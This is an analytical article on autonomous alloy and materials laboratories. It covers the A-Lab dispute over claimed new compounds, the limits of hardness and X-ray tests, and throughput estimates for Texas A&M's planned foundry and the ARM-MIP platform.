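The team adapted a commercial indenter so that a robot could reach it. Suction holds the foil against a block of porous aluminium, because a foil held only at its edges would bend under the tip. Some foils are too curved for this, so the team has to cut them with a laser and glue them to a piece of silica.

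Each instrument sends its data to a university data centre as soon as it collects them. Programs there correct the X-ray station's images for the detector's position and turn the rings in each image into a simple curve. A person or an AI agent can read the results and order the next tests through the same interface. Hufnagel and colleagues do not report a search in which an AI agent did this.

According to the paper, the X-ray and laser stations are 100 to 1,000 times as fast as conventional equipment. The laser station can fire thousands of shots a day, compared with a handful on a conventional gas gun, at about a thousandth of the cost per shot. At 25 shots a stack, 2,000 shots a day would require a new stack every 18 minutes, which seems achievable for a robot. However, the paper includes no log of a full day's work, so it is unclear how often the machines stop.

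AIMD-L also depends on people to make the samples. It has no equipment for heating, rolling or forging the metal, and the laser and indentation stations both need polished surfaces. Hufnagel and colleagues expect that rolling and forging would need a separate room because of the vibration, heat and dirt, perhaps with robots carrying samples between the rooms. The foundry would face the same problem if it put a press near its microscopes.

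### A minute, an hour or a day

The Johns Hopkins team chose X-ray diffraction over microscopy because it wanted large numbers of measurements. Its paper compares three methods:

| Method | Time per measurement | Finest detail | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy X-ray diffraction | About a minute | 0.2 mm | Little or none |
| EBSD | About an hour | 0.1 micrometres | Careful polishing |
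| High-resolution transmission electron microscopy | About a day | Under 1 nanometre | A slice thin enough for electrons to pass through |

In a foil 0.2 mm thick, the X-ray beam passes through some 2,000 grains, each 20 micrometres across. This gives a good average of the phases, but it reveals little about grain size unless the grains are extremely small, and it does not show where each phase is. Location matters because a little sigma phase may do limited harm when scattered inside the grains, but the same amount along the grain boundaries can help cracks spread.

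The obvious compromise is to scan every alloy with X-rays and examine a few under the microscope. This works if the X-ray results show which alloys need a closer look. The half-formed grains that spoiled some of BRAVE's single-phase alloys might appear in X-rays as an uneven pattern, but a laboratory that looked only at the list of phases would blame the alloys' composition instead.

### What hardness leaves out

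Hardness tests suit a robotic laboratory because they need only a small polished piece of metal. Hardness is also related to strength. As a rule of thumb, it is about three times the stress needed to keep deforming the metal, so a hardness of 3 GPa suggests a stress of about 1 GPa. But the test measures the metal after the indenter has deformed it by several percent. An alloy that yields at a low stress and then hardens a lot can therefore have the same hardness as one that yields at a higher stress and barely hardens. The Texas team measured the ratio of tensile to yield strength to detect this difference.

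Hardness is an even poorer indicator of ductility. Ranking by hardness alone would have put the four brittle sigma-phase alloys at the top of the first Texas search. AIMD-L has no tensile tester, and none of its stations directly measures how far a metal stretches before it breaks.

The copper-titanium demonstration shows that two tests of resistance to deformation can disagree. The team deposited copper and titanium on brass plates, partly covering the titanium source so that the titanium content rose from 0.1 to 6.5 at.% across the plate. They peeled off the foils, heated them at 900 °C for ten hours to mix the metals, and quenched them in oil. Hardness rose steadily with titanium content, but the Hugoniot elastic limit peaked at about 3 at.%, so choosing the hardest alloy would have meant missing the one that best resisted shock. Hufnagel and colleagues point out that the two tests deform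 the metal at different speeds and in different ways, and that the hardness test samples a much smaller region.

Fatigue and creep are less directly related to what an indenter measures. Fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, often from a flaw at the surface. A test of ten million cycles at 50 per second takes more than two days. Creep is slow stretching under a steady load at high temperature, and a test can easily last 1,000 hours. Hardness can even be a misleading guide to creep resistance. Fine grains make a metal harder at room temperature, but they often make it creep faster because atoms move more easily along grain boundaries.

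This is a particular problem for refractory alloys. The Johns Hopkins indenter can work at up to 500 °C, but the team has not automated heated tests, and 500 °C is far below the temperatures at which these alloys would replace nickel. A robotic laboratory could still use hardness to compare alloys cheaply if it also ran tensile tests on the promising ones and tested a few of those at high temperature.

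### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders, mostly oxides and phosphates. Its robots mix the ingredients, heat them, grind the product and measure its diffraction pattern. Software infers what the powder contains, and if less than half of it is the intended compound, the robots try a different recipe. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

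The software confirmed its identifications by Rietveld refinement. This method starts with a guess at which compounds are present, calculates the pattern they should give, and adjusts their amounts and crystal dimensions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. Because it tests only the compounds in the guess, a good fit does not prove that they are present, and another mixture might fit as well or better.

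Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the results online within days. He then reanalysed them in full with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds were new. They examined 36 that the A-Lab had classed as full successes and found very poor fits for 18 of them. In eight cases, the structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one. Three compounds were already in the literature with the same structure. The most common fault, in 24 cases, was a lack of evidence that the atoms were arranged as predicted.

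Each element in an ordered crystal has its own set of places, while in a disordered crystal two elements share places at random. The databases that supplied the A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because the calculations behind them cannot put a fraction of an atom in one place. Many of the targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

For example, the A-Lab reported a magnesium-nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, after people had reground and reheated the powder. The predicted ordered crystal should have given an extra diffraction peak near 21°, but the measured pattern had none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely in any proportion, and the crystal's repeat length changes almost in a straight line from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for nickel oxide. At three parts magnesium to one part nickel, it should be

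0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 Å

The A-Lab's value was also 4.203 Å. The robots had very probably made an ordinary mixture that chemists had studied for years.

Diffraction sometimes cannot show which of two elements occupies a given position in a crystal. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and swapping them barely changes the pattern. The A-Lab claimed to have made a compound of lead, tin and antimony whose disordered version, related to the pigment Naples yellow, was already known.

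Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the results in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he wrote that a person could certainly do a better refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim that the lab made new materials, which depended on the software being right.

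By January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues had corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, they said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and judged four others inconclusive, leaving 36 successes out of 57 (not the same 36 that the critics examined). In the corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, they say that manual refinement gives a satisfactory fit for each of the 36 only if it includes the target, and they count a partly disordered version as the target.

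The correction largely concedes the critics' argument about novelty. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as making a predicted compound. The critics' stricter standard seems better for testing predictions. Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida applied a strict standard to 34 predicted compounds that they tried to make by arc melting. Only three were previously unreported compounds that formed a predicted ordered structure. Ten others formed disordered versions, and most of the rest split into several phases or could not be identified.

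The Florida group also found out late that three of its compounds were already known. One was in the standard database of measured crystal structures, although the database of predictions listed it as "theoretical". So people can make the same mistake as the A-Lab, though these researchers caught theirs before publication.

The software is improving. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that tests several hypotheses about the phases in a pattern instead of one. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab is still running, at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the laboratory alerts a graduate student, who looks through its cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

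### Catching errors in an alloy laboratory

An alloy laboratory has less reason to care whether a compound is new, but order matters to it as well. L1₂, the ordered form of FCC that disqualified two alloys in the first Texas search, has one element at the corners of the cube and another on the faces. Ordering adds extra peaks, whose strength relative to the ordinary ones is roughly

(Z₁ − Z₂)² / (Z₁ + 3Z₂)²

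where Z₁ and Z₂ are the atomic numbers of the corner and face elements. For aluminium and nickel (13 and 28) this is 2.4%, which a careful measurement can detect. For iron and nickel (26 and 28) it is 0.03%, which would usually disappear in the noise. A program that reports "single-phase FCC" for such an alloy may simply be unable to see the difference. It should say so, and the laboratory should send the important cases to an electron microscope.

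The general remedy is for the software to try the likely alternatives, such as FCC with some sigma phase, and report how well each fits. A second kind of measurement also helps, as it did with the faulty composition readings in the refractory search.

The laboratory can detect drift in its instruments by testing reference samples. The indenter could use a piece of fused silica, whose hardness and stiffness are well known, and the tensile machine could use a bar of ordinary steel from a single batch. If the reading for the steel changes by 5% in a month, a similar change in the readings for the alloys is probably due to the machine. The laboratory should also send a familiar alloy through the whole process from time to time, because testing silica cannot reveal a bad melt or a badly cut specimen.

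Repeats are especially important for the best results, because the highest of many readings is likely to be too high by chance. Suppose that 48 alloys all have the same true strength and that the measurements scatter with a standard deviation of 20 MPa, a figure chosen only as an example. The highest reading will then be about 45 MPa above the true value on average, which is more than the 39 MPa by which the best yield strength rose during BRAVE. Making the top alloy again from raw metal and testing it would show how much of its lead is real. Testing more specimens from the same ingot would not catch an error in the ingot itself.

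Errors also affect which alloys the software picks next. If a reading is too high, the software will probably pick similar alloys, and their ordinary results will correct the mistake after some wasted work. A reading that is too low is worse, because the software may avoid similar alloys and leave the error uncorrected. Remaking a few of the apparent failures would therefore be worth the furnace time.

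Automatic data clean-up carries a similar risk. The Johns Hopkins indenter discards failed tests and any values outside preset limits. This is sensible when the tip slips or touches dust, but an exceptional alloy could also produce values outside the limits. The laboratory should keep the rejected data and have someone look at them.

Ross King, who built early robot scientists, warns that such machines could "automate error". In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), he calls for rigorous evaluation and a complete record of where each result came from. For an alloy, that record should include the batch of raw metal, the furnace settings, the raw diffraction pattern and the version of the software that interpreted it. If the software turns out to be wrong, the laboratory can reinterpret the old patterns without remaking the alloys.

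Someone still has to look at the patterns. Checking 100 alloys a week at ten minutes each would take one expert about 17 hours, or two working days. A laboratory could save most of that time by reviewing only the record-breaking alloys, the surprising failures and a random sample of the rest.

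## Whether development can fall from months to a week

According to Texas A&M Stories, the university expects the foundry to cut the development of an alloy, from first idea through testing, "from months to a week or less". That wording could refer to making and testing one alloy, completing one round with a batch, or finishing a whole search. It probably doesn't refer to average output, since the students already complete five or six alloys a week by hand.

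The best public baseline is the timing that Hastings and colleagues assumed in their simulation of batch testing:

| What would take a week | Time by hand | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| One alloy, made and tested on its own | 2 weeks | 2 times |
| One round with a batch of 20 | 6 weeks | 6 times |
| A search of five rounds | 30 weeks | 30 times |

"Months" better describes the time needed for a batch of alloys or a whole search than for a single alloy. *Illustrating an Effective Workflow for Accelerated Materials Discovery* (Mulukutla, Person and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for the team's first search, which allowed two months for each of five rounds and another two months for planning and reports. Neither the six weeks nor the two months is a measured time, since the first is an assumption and the second a plan.

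The university's one-week figure most likely refers to a single batch. Karaman told Texas A&M University that experiments that once required years of labour would take weeks at ARM-MIP, so he doesn't seem to expect a whole search to take only one week. At a week per batch, five batches would take five weeks instead of 30. Finishing all five in one week would leave less than 34 hours for each. In the BRAVE search, the team homogenized the metal for 24 hours and gave the microscope samples a final polish of 12 hours, so these two steps alone add up to 36 hours.

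### Fixed time and time that robots can save

Some steps take the same time whether a student or a robot loads the machine. The settings that Mulukutla and colleagues published for BRAVE allow a rough count for a batch of 16 alloys:

| Step | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | One furnace run | 24 |
| Heating after rolling | One furnace run | 0.5 |
| Final polish for microscopy | 16 samples together | 12 |
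| Measuring composition | 16 alloys × 15 points × 50 seconds | 3.3 |
| Tensile tests | 32 specimens × 1,000 seconds | 8.9 |

The tensile machine stretches a specimen by 0.05% of its length per second, so testing a ductile alloy that stretches by 50% takes 1,000 seconds. The total is about 49 hours. A second tensile machine would shorten this a little, but the furnace treatment would still take a day. The total excludes melting, rolling, cutting and hardness tests, which robots or extra machines could speed up.

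As an illustration, suppose that two of the 42 days are fixed and that robots do everything else s times faster. The round then takes

T = 2 + 40/s days

To reach seven days, s has to be 8. Even with infinitely fast robots, the round would still take the two days of fixed time. The required s depends heavily on that fixed time. BRAVE homogenized different alloys at different temperatures, between 950 and 1,150 °C. If a batch needed three temperatures and the foundry had one furnace, the fixed time would rise to four days, and the other steps would have to run almost 13 times faster.

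Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people share with AI, where human judgement is the part that nobody can speed up. This matters for the foundry too, because the Texas team made group decisions at a weekly video meeting during its first search. A question that came up just after one meeting and waited for the next would use up the whole week.

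In their 2024 account of the first search, Mulukutla and colleagues list several delays that help explain the other 40 days. The team spent the first month and a half setting up sample names, folders and forms. Its members worked at institutions in four time zones. Cutting and polishing held up the later tests, and polishing a large batch sometimes took several days because the alloys wore so differently. The hardness machine's standard holders did not fit all the samples. The first method for measuring strain-rate sensitivity gave impossible negative values, so the team had to replace it. People also had to measure the area of 144 dents by hand in each round.

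An integrated laboratory would avoid many of these delays, some of them without robots. For example, a new way of mounting samples in BRAVE's third round doubled the number polished in each batch, and the team plans to reach 48, six times the original number.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) attributes the speed of robotic chemistry and drug screening mainly to robots working in parallel and without breaks, and less to their doing each task faster. A person on a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. If the 40 days consisted entirely of work done on that schedule, robots working day and night at a human pace would finish it in about nine and a half days. With the two fixed days, the round would take 11 or 12 days, so the foundry would still have to do the work about twice as fast to finish in a week.

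Samples probably spend much of the 40 days waiting for a person or a machine. A week per round therefore looks achievable for alloys like those in BRAVE, if robots can handle the rolling and cutting. Whether refractory alloys could move as fast is harder to judge, because the team has not published a search in which it forged or rolled them.

### Queues, breakdowns and failed samples

A sample that arrives while a machine is busy has to wait, and the wait grows quickly as the machine gets busier. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and job lengths vary at random, the average wait is

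W = S × u / (1 − u)

where S is the average length of a job and u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. For a three-hour job, the wait is 12 hours at 80% use and 57 hours at 95%. Jobs of equal length would halve these figures, but a laboratory with five or six busy machines could still lose most of its week to queues. To keep a one-week promise, the foundry would have to leave its machines idle part of the time or buy spares. That is a difficult choice on $2 million, since idle furnaces look like waste.

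The slowest step also limits how much the whole line can make. *The Evolution of Materials Acceleration Platforms* (2021) gives an example from an automated line for solar cells. One coating step took 42 minutes per batch, so the line could process at most 34 batches a day, or 272 samples at eight per batch. On a typical working day at the time, it processed 36 samples. Smaller batches and a shorter day explain some of the difference, but the gap is still a good reason to ask whether a laboratory's throughput figure is its maximum capacity or its actual output.

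If a line has ten machines that each work 98% of the time, and it stops whenever one of them fails, it runs only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A two-day repair would extend a seven-day round to nine days unless another machine could take over.

An alloy that forms the sigma phase doesn't need to be remade, but it takes up a place in the batch without giving usable strength data. At the failure rate of BRAVE's third round, nine in 16, a laboratory that made 50 alloys a month would get usable strength data on about 22. At the first round's rate, one in 16, it would get about 47. An ingot that fails because of a bad melt has to be remade from raw metal, which could easily add three or four days.

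### Turnaround and output

Turnaround is the time from choosing an alloy to having its results. Output is the number of alloys that a laboratory finishes per month. A laboratory can improve either without the other. In a steady state, they are related by Little's law:

alloys in progress = output × turnaround

ARM-MIP's targets are 50 alloys a month in its first year and more than 200 in its sixth. With a one-week turnaround and a 30-day month, it would have about 12 alloys in progress at once at 50 a month, and about 47 at 200. The Texas students averaged 24 a month over four years. If each alloy took six weeks, they had about 34 in progress at once. A robotic laboratory with a one-week turnaround could therefore double their output while tracking about a third as many samples.

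A laboratory can have high output even if each sample takes a long time. *ALBATROSS* (2025) describes a robot that assembles and tests small battery cells. Each test takes about six days, but the system can test up to 240 cells a month because it runs about 48 tests at once. The same applies to the 24-hour furnace treatment. At 200 alloys a month, an average of only seven would be in the furnace at any time, and a furnace can hold several small ingots if they need the same temperature.

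A short turnaround is useful mainly because the team can train the software on new results sooner. With one-week rounds, the team could revise its predictions 52 times a year, compared with eight times at six weeks per round. It could also work in smaller batches without reducing its yearly output.

### What studies have measured

Most published speed-ups for self-driving laboratories count experiments instead of days. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies and defined the acceleration factor as

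AF = n_ref / n_AL

where n_AL is the number of experiments that the software needs to reach a given result and n_ref is the number that a reference method needs. The median was 6, and the values ranged from 1.3 to 100. All of this gain comes from better choices. Faster robots would not change the factor at all, because they shorten each experiment without reducing the number.

The reference method was usually random picking. Only seven of the 33 values in the review's table come from separate physical experiments with each method. The others, including the factor of 100 for thin metal films, come from computer models or from replaying a search on old data. The speedup also depends on the target. In a search for tough mechanical structures, the software was 18 times faster at matching the best design from a regular grid of tests. When the researchers used the software's own best design as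 the target, the factor was 56.

Comparisons with people are rare and show smaller gains. The table has two, both with a factor of 1.3, one of which compares people with random search. In the other, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and the software needed ten. That problem had only one variable, which suits people. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a contest between software and 50 chemists to optimize a reaction with ten variables. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the software was ahead by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

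None of these benchmarks measured the strength of a melted alloy. For alloys, the simulation by Hastings and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the gains from better choices and faster handling combine. Random picking needed about 500 tests, and the software needed 80. In batches of 20 that take six weeks each, random picking would take 150 weeks and the software would take 24. If robots cut each batch to a week, the 24 weeks would fall to four. Better choices would then make the work about six times faster, and faster handling would make it six times faster again.

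The team already has the software, so the foundry would add only the second factor. The first factor is also likely to be smaller in a real search than in this easy simulation. Texas A&M University says that BIRDSHOT has shown a "100-fold acceleration" of alloy discovery, but gives no baseline. The team did not measure a speed-up of that size in any of its three published searches.

*By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* (2022) similarly separated the gains in a search for catalysts. Automation, faster calculations and better choices together made the search more than ten times faster. But every experiment was a computer calculation, which needs no furnace and can run on as many processors as the researchers can afford.

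In laboratories that handle real materials, physical work is now the main limit on speed. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) makes this point about slow, expensive experiments, in which the AI's steps take little of the total time. It proposes that an AI agent accept a prediction when the uncertainty is low and order a real measurement otherwise. The foundry could save time this way, for instance by skipping the tensile test when an X-ray pattern already shows a lot of sigma phase. It would need reliable uncertainty estimates, though, because the agent would not order a measurement to check a wrong prediction it was confident in.

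The review also found that the software's advantage over random picking tended to peak after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, which is a rough guide to how long a search should last. An alloy of eight metals has seven independent variables, because the shares must add up to 100%, so the peak would come at 70 to 140 alloys. BRAVE stopped at 48 alloys. At 16 alloys a week, the foundry would need five to nine weeks to reach the peak.

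### From a good sample to a certified part

A promising 35 g ingot must still be developed into a product, and *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) puts the usual time from laboratory discovery to commercial product at 10 to 20 years. Cutting a five-round search from 30 weeks to five would save about half a year, or 2.5 to 5% of that time.

Turbine blades of titanium aluminide, a light alloy of titanium and aluminium, took even longer. General Electric obtained a US patent on its version, which also contains chromium and niobium, in 1989. It ran cast blades in a test engine in 1993, and the alloy entered airline service in the GEnx engine in about 2011. Engineers spent most of those 22 years learning how to cast and machine a metal that is brittle at room temperature, and how to design parts that would tolerate damage. Many refractory alloys are brittle too, so finding them faster would probably still leave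 much of the same work.

Scaling up can change the metal. A large ingot cools more slowly than a small button, so its dendrites grow further apart and it takes longer to homogenize. If the spacing were five times as wide, a one-day treatment would take 25 days to achieve the same result. The manufacturer might have to change the alloy or the process, and then some of the original measurements would no longer apply.

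Creep and fatigue tests are also slow. A 1,000-hour creep test takes six weeks, as long as one of the team's whole rounds. Engineers can shorten it by testing at a higher temperature and converting the result with the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T(20 + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time to failure in hours. Under the same load, two tests with the same P should be equivalent. For example, 10,000 hours at 1,100 °C corresponds to 100 hours at about 1,225 °C, which would fit into a week. But the constant 20 is a rule of thumb, and at the higher temperature the alloy may change phase or deform in a different way. Regulators and engine makers therefore still want some long tests. A dozen fatigue tests of ten million cycles each, at 50 cycles per second, would occupy one machine for four weeks.

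Certification requires many repeats. For critical aircraft parts, designers often use a strength that at least 99% of the metal will exceed, with 95% confidence. If they make no assumption about how strength varies and simply take the lowest test result, they need n tests, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 299. That would take 75 of the Texas team's ingots, all of the same alloy, at four tensile specimens per ingot. Assuming a particular statistical distribution reduces the number of specimens needed, but the tests have to cover several production batches, which a laboratory making 35 g ingots cannot supply.

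Other projects aim to shorten these later stages. Control Design's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Autonomous Resource collaborate to accelerate AI-enabled manufacturing* describes a partnership that aims to cut manufacturing and qualification from years to months. Karaman and Arróyave are also working on certification, as Texas A&M Engineering's *Transforming the certification process of 3D printed critical components* (2025) explains. A supercomputer currently needs 18 months on average to predict the lifespan of one 3D-printed part. The US defence research agency DARPA wants to reduce this to three days on a laptop. If the project succeeds, it would save about three times as much calendar time on a single part as the foundry would save on a five-round search.

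## Whether it would be the first of its kind

In a Texas A&M Stories release, the university calls the foundry "academia's first automated lab" to develop and test new metals with AI and robotics, and later "the first lab of its kind in academia". Its reason is that existing self-driving laboratories work with materials that are fairly easy to make and can't handle new alloys at up to 3,000 °C.

The version under the headline is much easier to disprove. One university laboratory that already makes and tests new alloys with AI and robots would be enough, whatever temperature it reaches. The longer version requires the laboratory to belong to a university, work with solid pieces of metal, reach very high temperatures, automate everything from idea to test, and let software choose the next experiment. Laboratories elsewhere already meet some of these conditions, so the longer claim depends on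 no other laboratory meeting all five.

### Why most self-driving laboratories avoid metals

The university's reason is broadly right. Hufnagel and colleagues observe that most automated laboratories work on functional materials, which are used for their electrical, optical or chemical behaviour, such as battery powders and the thin films in solar cells. Their properties depend mainly on which crystal phase is present, so a laboratory can make a powder, check its phase by X-ray diffraction and go on to the next sample.

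A metal's strength also depends on its microstructure, and even on the size of the test piece. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick may have the same composition as a forged bar but behave quite differently. Hufnagel and colleagues give three reasons automation has lagged for such materials: mechanical properties are hard to calculate, forging and sample preparation are slow and hard to automate, and microstructure is hard to measure.

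High temperature alone is less of an obstacle. *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026), published by AZoRobotics a day after the Texas announcement, describes a self-driving laboratory that weighs and mixes chemical ingredients, heats them in a high-temperature furnace and retrieves the samples. This is probably the University of Nottingham laboratory that Attwood's *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (2026) described in November. A coating is still easier to make than a forged piece of metal, and ordinary laboratory furnaces operate well below 3,000 °C.

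If the foundry is first at anything, it will be because of its robots, since software has already chosen heat-resistant alloys. The Texas team used software this way in its refractory search. *Active Learning Discovery of High Temperature Oxidation Resistant Refractory Complex Concentrated Alloys* (Bejjipurapu, Karumuri and colleagues, 2025) used a Gaussian process to pick batches of alloys that resist oxidation. One of those alloys is 40% aluminium and only 5% molybdenum, so researchers use the word "refractory" loosely.

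### The Toronto laboratory

The best counterexample is at the University of Toronto, where Yu Zou's group prints and tests alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium. Zou worked with Jason Hattrick-Simpers on a paper in *npj Advanced Manufacturing*, with the PhD student Ajay Talbot as lead author. U of T Engineering's *Self-driving lab leverages AI to develop tough new 3D-printable metal alloys* describes a self-driving laboratory that follows up leads "with minimal human intervention". The laboratory found six promising alloys in a few weeks.

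The group uses directed energy deposition, and the printer can change the alloy as it goes by varying the proportions of the metal powders. *Design of New NiCoCr Alloys for Additive Manufacturing through High-Throughput Experiments* (Talbot and Zou, 2025) describes printing several compositions on one plate, which makes testing faster than handling alloys one at a time. Printing also avoids the arc furnace, the repeated flipping and the press.

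The group first tried 90 combinations of laser power, scanning speed and powder feed rate to find settings that gave dense metal, according to Lab Manager. Too little energy leaves pores and unmelted powder, while too much can boil the metal and leave a different kind of pore. The group chose the settings before comparing the alloys, so an alloy that cracked might have printed well at other settings.

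The search began with data on 27 alloys. The software, ALPHA-AM, described each alloy by 21 quantities related to its thermodynamics, phases and properties, and chose new alloys over six rounds. In some rounds it looked for alloys likely to print well, and in others it took more risk to find harder ones.

One of the riskier choices developed hot cracks, which form when the last liquid between the grains is still freezing and the shrinking metal around it pulls apart. The group added the failure to the model, which then moved back towards alloys that print well. The Toronto software could adjust to such a failure, but BRAVE could not, because BRAVE's risk model learned nothing from the alloys that broke during rolling.

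The Toronto search was much smaller, though. With steps of 4 at.%, three metals give 348 alloys, compared with 3,365,848 for BRAVE's eight. If the 27 starting alloys all came from the same three metals, they already covered about 8% of those 348 alloys. Talbot calls the system relatively simple and wants to go up to ten or twelve elements.

### How good the Toronto alloys are

At room temperature, the six alloys were about 40% harder than one with equal parts of nickel, cobalt and chromium. Two of them also did well when hot:

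| Alloy | Test | Compared with equal parts | Compared with Inconel 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% Ni, 62% Co, 26% Cr | Hardness at 600 °C | 46.2% harder | 4.4% harder |
| 36% Ni, 14% Co, 50% Cr | Weight gained from oxidation at 1,000 °C | Not given | 84.6% less |

Inconel 625 is a commercial nickel alloy with many ingredients. The two hardness figures imply that it was about 40% harder than the equal-parts alloy at 600 °C (1.462 / 1.044 = 1.40), so most of the 46.2% improvement was needed to match Inconel 625. The remaining 4.4% lead over it is small for a hardness test, and neither the university nor Lab Manager gives a margin of error. Talbot calls Inconel 625 the industry standard for this use, but Inconel 718, which engine makers use for highly stressed parts at similar temperatures, would have been a more demanding comparison.

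The oxidation result is more impressive, since the Toronto alloy gained less than a sixth as much weight as Inconel 625. It is also less surprising, because the alloy has more than twice as much chromium, which forms an oxide layer that protects the metal underneath. The group hopes to reach 1,200 °C, where that layer may help less because chromium oxide slowly evaporates in hot air. So much chromium can also make an alloy brittle, and the study did not measure ductility or fatigue life.

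The claim about the foundry depends less on the quality of the alloys than on how the group made and tested them. The Toronto laboratory belongs to a university, and its software chose the alloys. Printed metal counts as bulk metal in Hufnagel and colleagues' view, because manufacturers make solid parts by printing. Six rounds in "a few weeks" is close to the pace that Texas A&M promises, although that time may not include the 27 starting alloys or the work on the printer settings.

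The laboratory doesn't meet the temperature condition. Its metals melt between 1,455 and 1,907 °C, and its hottest reported test was at 1,000 °C. It is harder to tell whether the laboratory automates everything from idea to test, because neither U of T Engineering nor Lab Manager lists the steps that people carried out. Hardness tests usually need a flat, polished surface, and an oxidation test needs a sample weighed before and after heating. Students probably polished the samples and carried them between machines, which is some of the work that Texas A&M wants to give to robots.

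### Wisconsin and Johns Hopkins

AlloyBot, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's robotic melter, comes closer to the foundry's temperatures, since it has already melted a refractory alloy containing tantalum. But its robots only work until the ingot is made, and the automatic testing and AI are still only planned.

The university also has funding for a much larger project. *New UW-Madison center accelerates discovery where materials meet their limits* (Meiller, 2026) describes a grant of nearly $25 million from the NSF for a centre, directed by Izabela Szlufarska, that will open the Hard Materials Lab to outside users. The centre will have equipment for making, printing, measuring and testing ceramics and composites as well as metals, and will use AI to analyse the results. The first users should arrive early in 2028, and the university expects the laboratory to be fully operational by 2030.

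Photographs of AlloyBot illustrate Meiller's article, so the machine will probably have some part in the new laboratory. If the Wisconsin group connects its melter to automatic testing before the foundry opens, its laboratory could be the first of this kind. The group already has one working machine and has published a price list and videos for it, while Texas A&M has published neither for the foundry.

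At AIMD-L at Johns Hopkins, robots test the metal, but people make the samples. Hufnagel and colleagues describe it as automated now and "ultimately autonomous". Combining AIMD-L's instruments with AlloyBot's melter would come quite close to the foundry, but someone would still have to build the machines that turn a button of metal into a flat foil.

### ARM-MIP, the same team's larger laboratory

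The project that most complicates calling the foundry the first of its kind is also at Texas A&M. The university announced the Autonomous Robotic Metallurgist Materials Innovation Platform (ARM-MIP) on 3 August 2026, twelve weeks before the foundry announcement. The NSF is paying $24.9 million for it over six years. Arróyave and Karaman, who lead the foundry, will also be ARM-MIP's director and co-director.

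ARM-MIP will be at RELLIS, a research campus in the neighbouring city of Bryan that also hosts an Army testing hub. Texas A&M University says that robots there will melt, shape, heat-treat and test alloys around the clock, and that AI will analyse each result and choose what to make next. This describes an automated alloy laboratory in more detail than the university has given for the foundry, whose robots will "mix, melt and test".

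The difference matters because, in the Texas team's own searches, the change from hot forging to cold rolling and reheating probably improved the strength ratio more than the choice of composition did. ARM-MIP will search over processing as well as composition. With 1,000 possible alloys, five heating temperatures, three cooling rates and four amounts of rolling, the software would have 60,000 combinations to consider instead of 1,000. It would need many more samples, or better predictions, to search them equally well.

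If ARM-MIP's output rose by the same amount each year, from its first-year target of 50 alloys a month to 200 in the sixth, the total over six years would be

12 × (50 + 80 + 110 + 140 + 170 + 200) = 9,000 alloys

That is nearly eight times the roughly 1,150 that students made by hand in four years. Dividing the grant by 9,000 gives about $2,800 per alloy, against a few hundred dollars for each BRAVE alloy by the team's own estimate. The comparison is unfair to ARM-MIP because its grant also pays for training, software and machines that should last beyond six years, and because the BRAVE figure looks too low. But 9,000 is a generous total, since it leaves no time for building the laboratory. Robots will probably speed up the team's work before they reduce the cost of each alloy.

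### Who can use ARM-MIP

ARM-MIP is a user facility, which means outside researchers can apply to run experiments there. American academics will pay nothing. Companies can use it on commercial terms, and they will settle who owns any inventions before a project starts. Users can come to Texas, send samples, or send a scientific question and get help planning the work.

The university expects more than 200 users a year. The NSF expects each of its new platforms, in Texas and Wisconsin, to host "dozens of visiting scientists each year". The two figures are compatible if most of the Texas users work remotely. The NSF will select the experiments by competitive review, and it estimates that 10–20% of the visitors will come from institutions that spend comparatively little on research.

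By the sixth year, outside users should have half the equipment time. At 200 alloys a month, that would leave the Texas researchers about 100, still four times the students' average. The university also plans to train more than 300 researchers and to release the data, software and methods, including the failed experiments. Multiscale Technologies, the founding industry partner, will supply the software for sharing them. Publishing failures would help other laboratories a good deal, because a model trained only on successful alloys can't learn where the sigma phase begins.

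The university has not explained how the foundry will relate to ARM-MIP. Neither its August article on ARM-MIP nor its October release on the foundry mentions the other project or any sharing of equipment, staff or software, even though the same two people are in charge of both projects.

There are sensible reasons to have two laboratories. The team could test new robots at the foundry before installing them at RELLIS, where a breakdown would hold up outside users. It could also keep the foundry for its own students, or for refractory alloys that need a different furnace. These are guesses, and the foundry could equally end up as a small extension of ARM-MIP.

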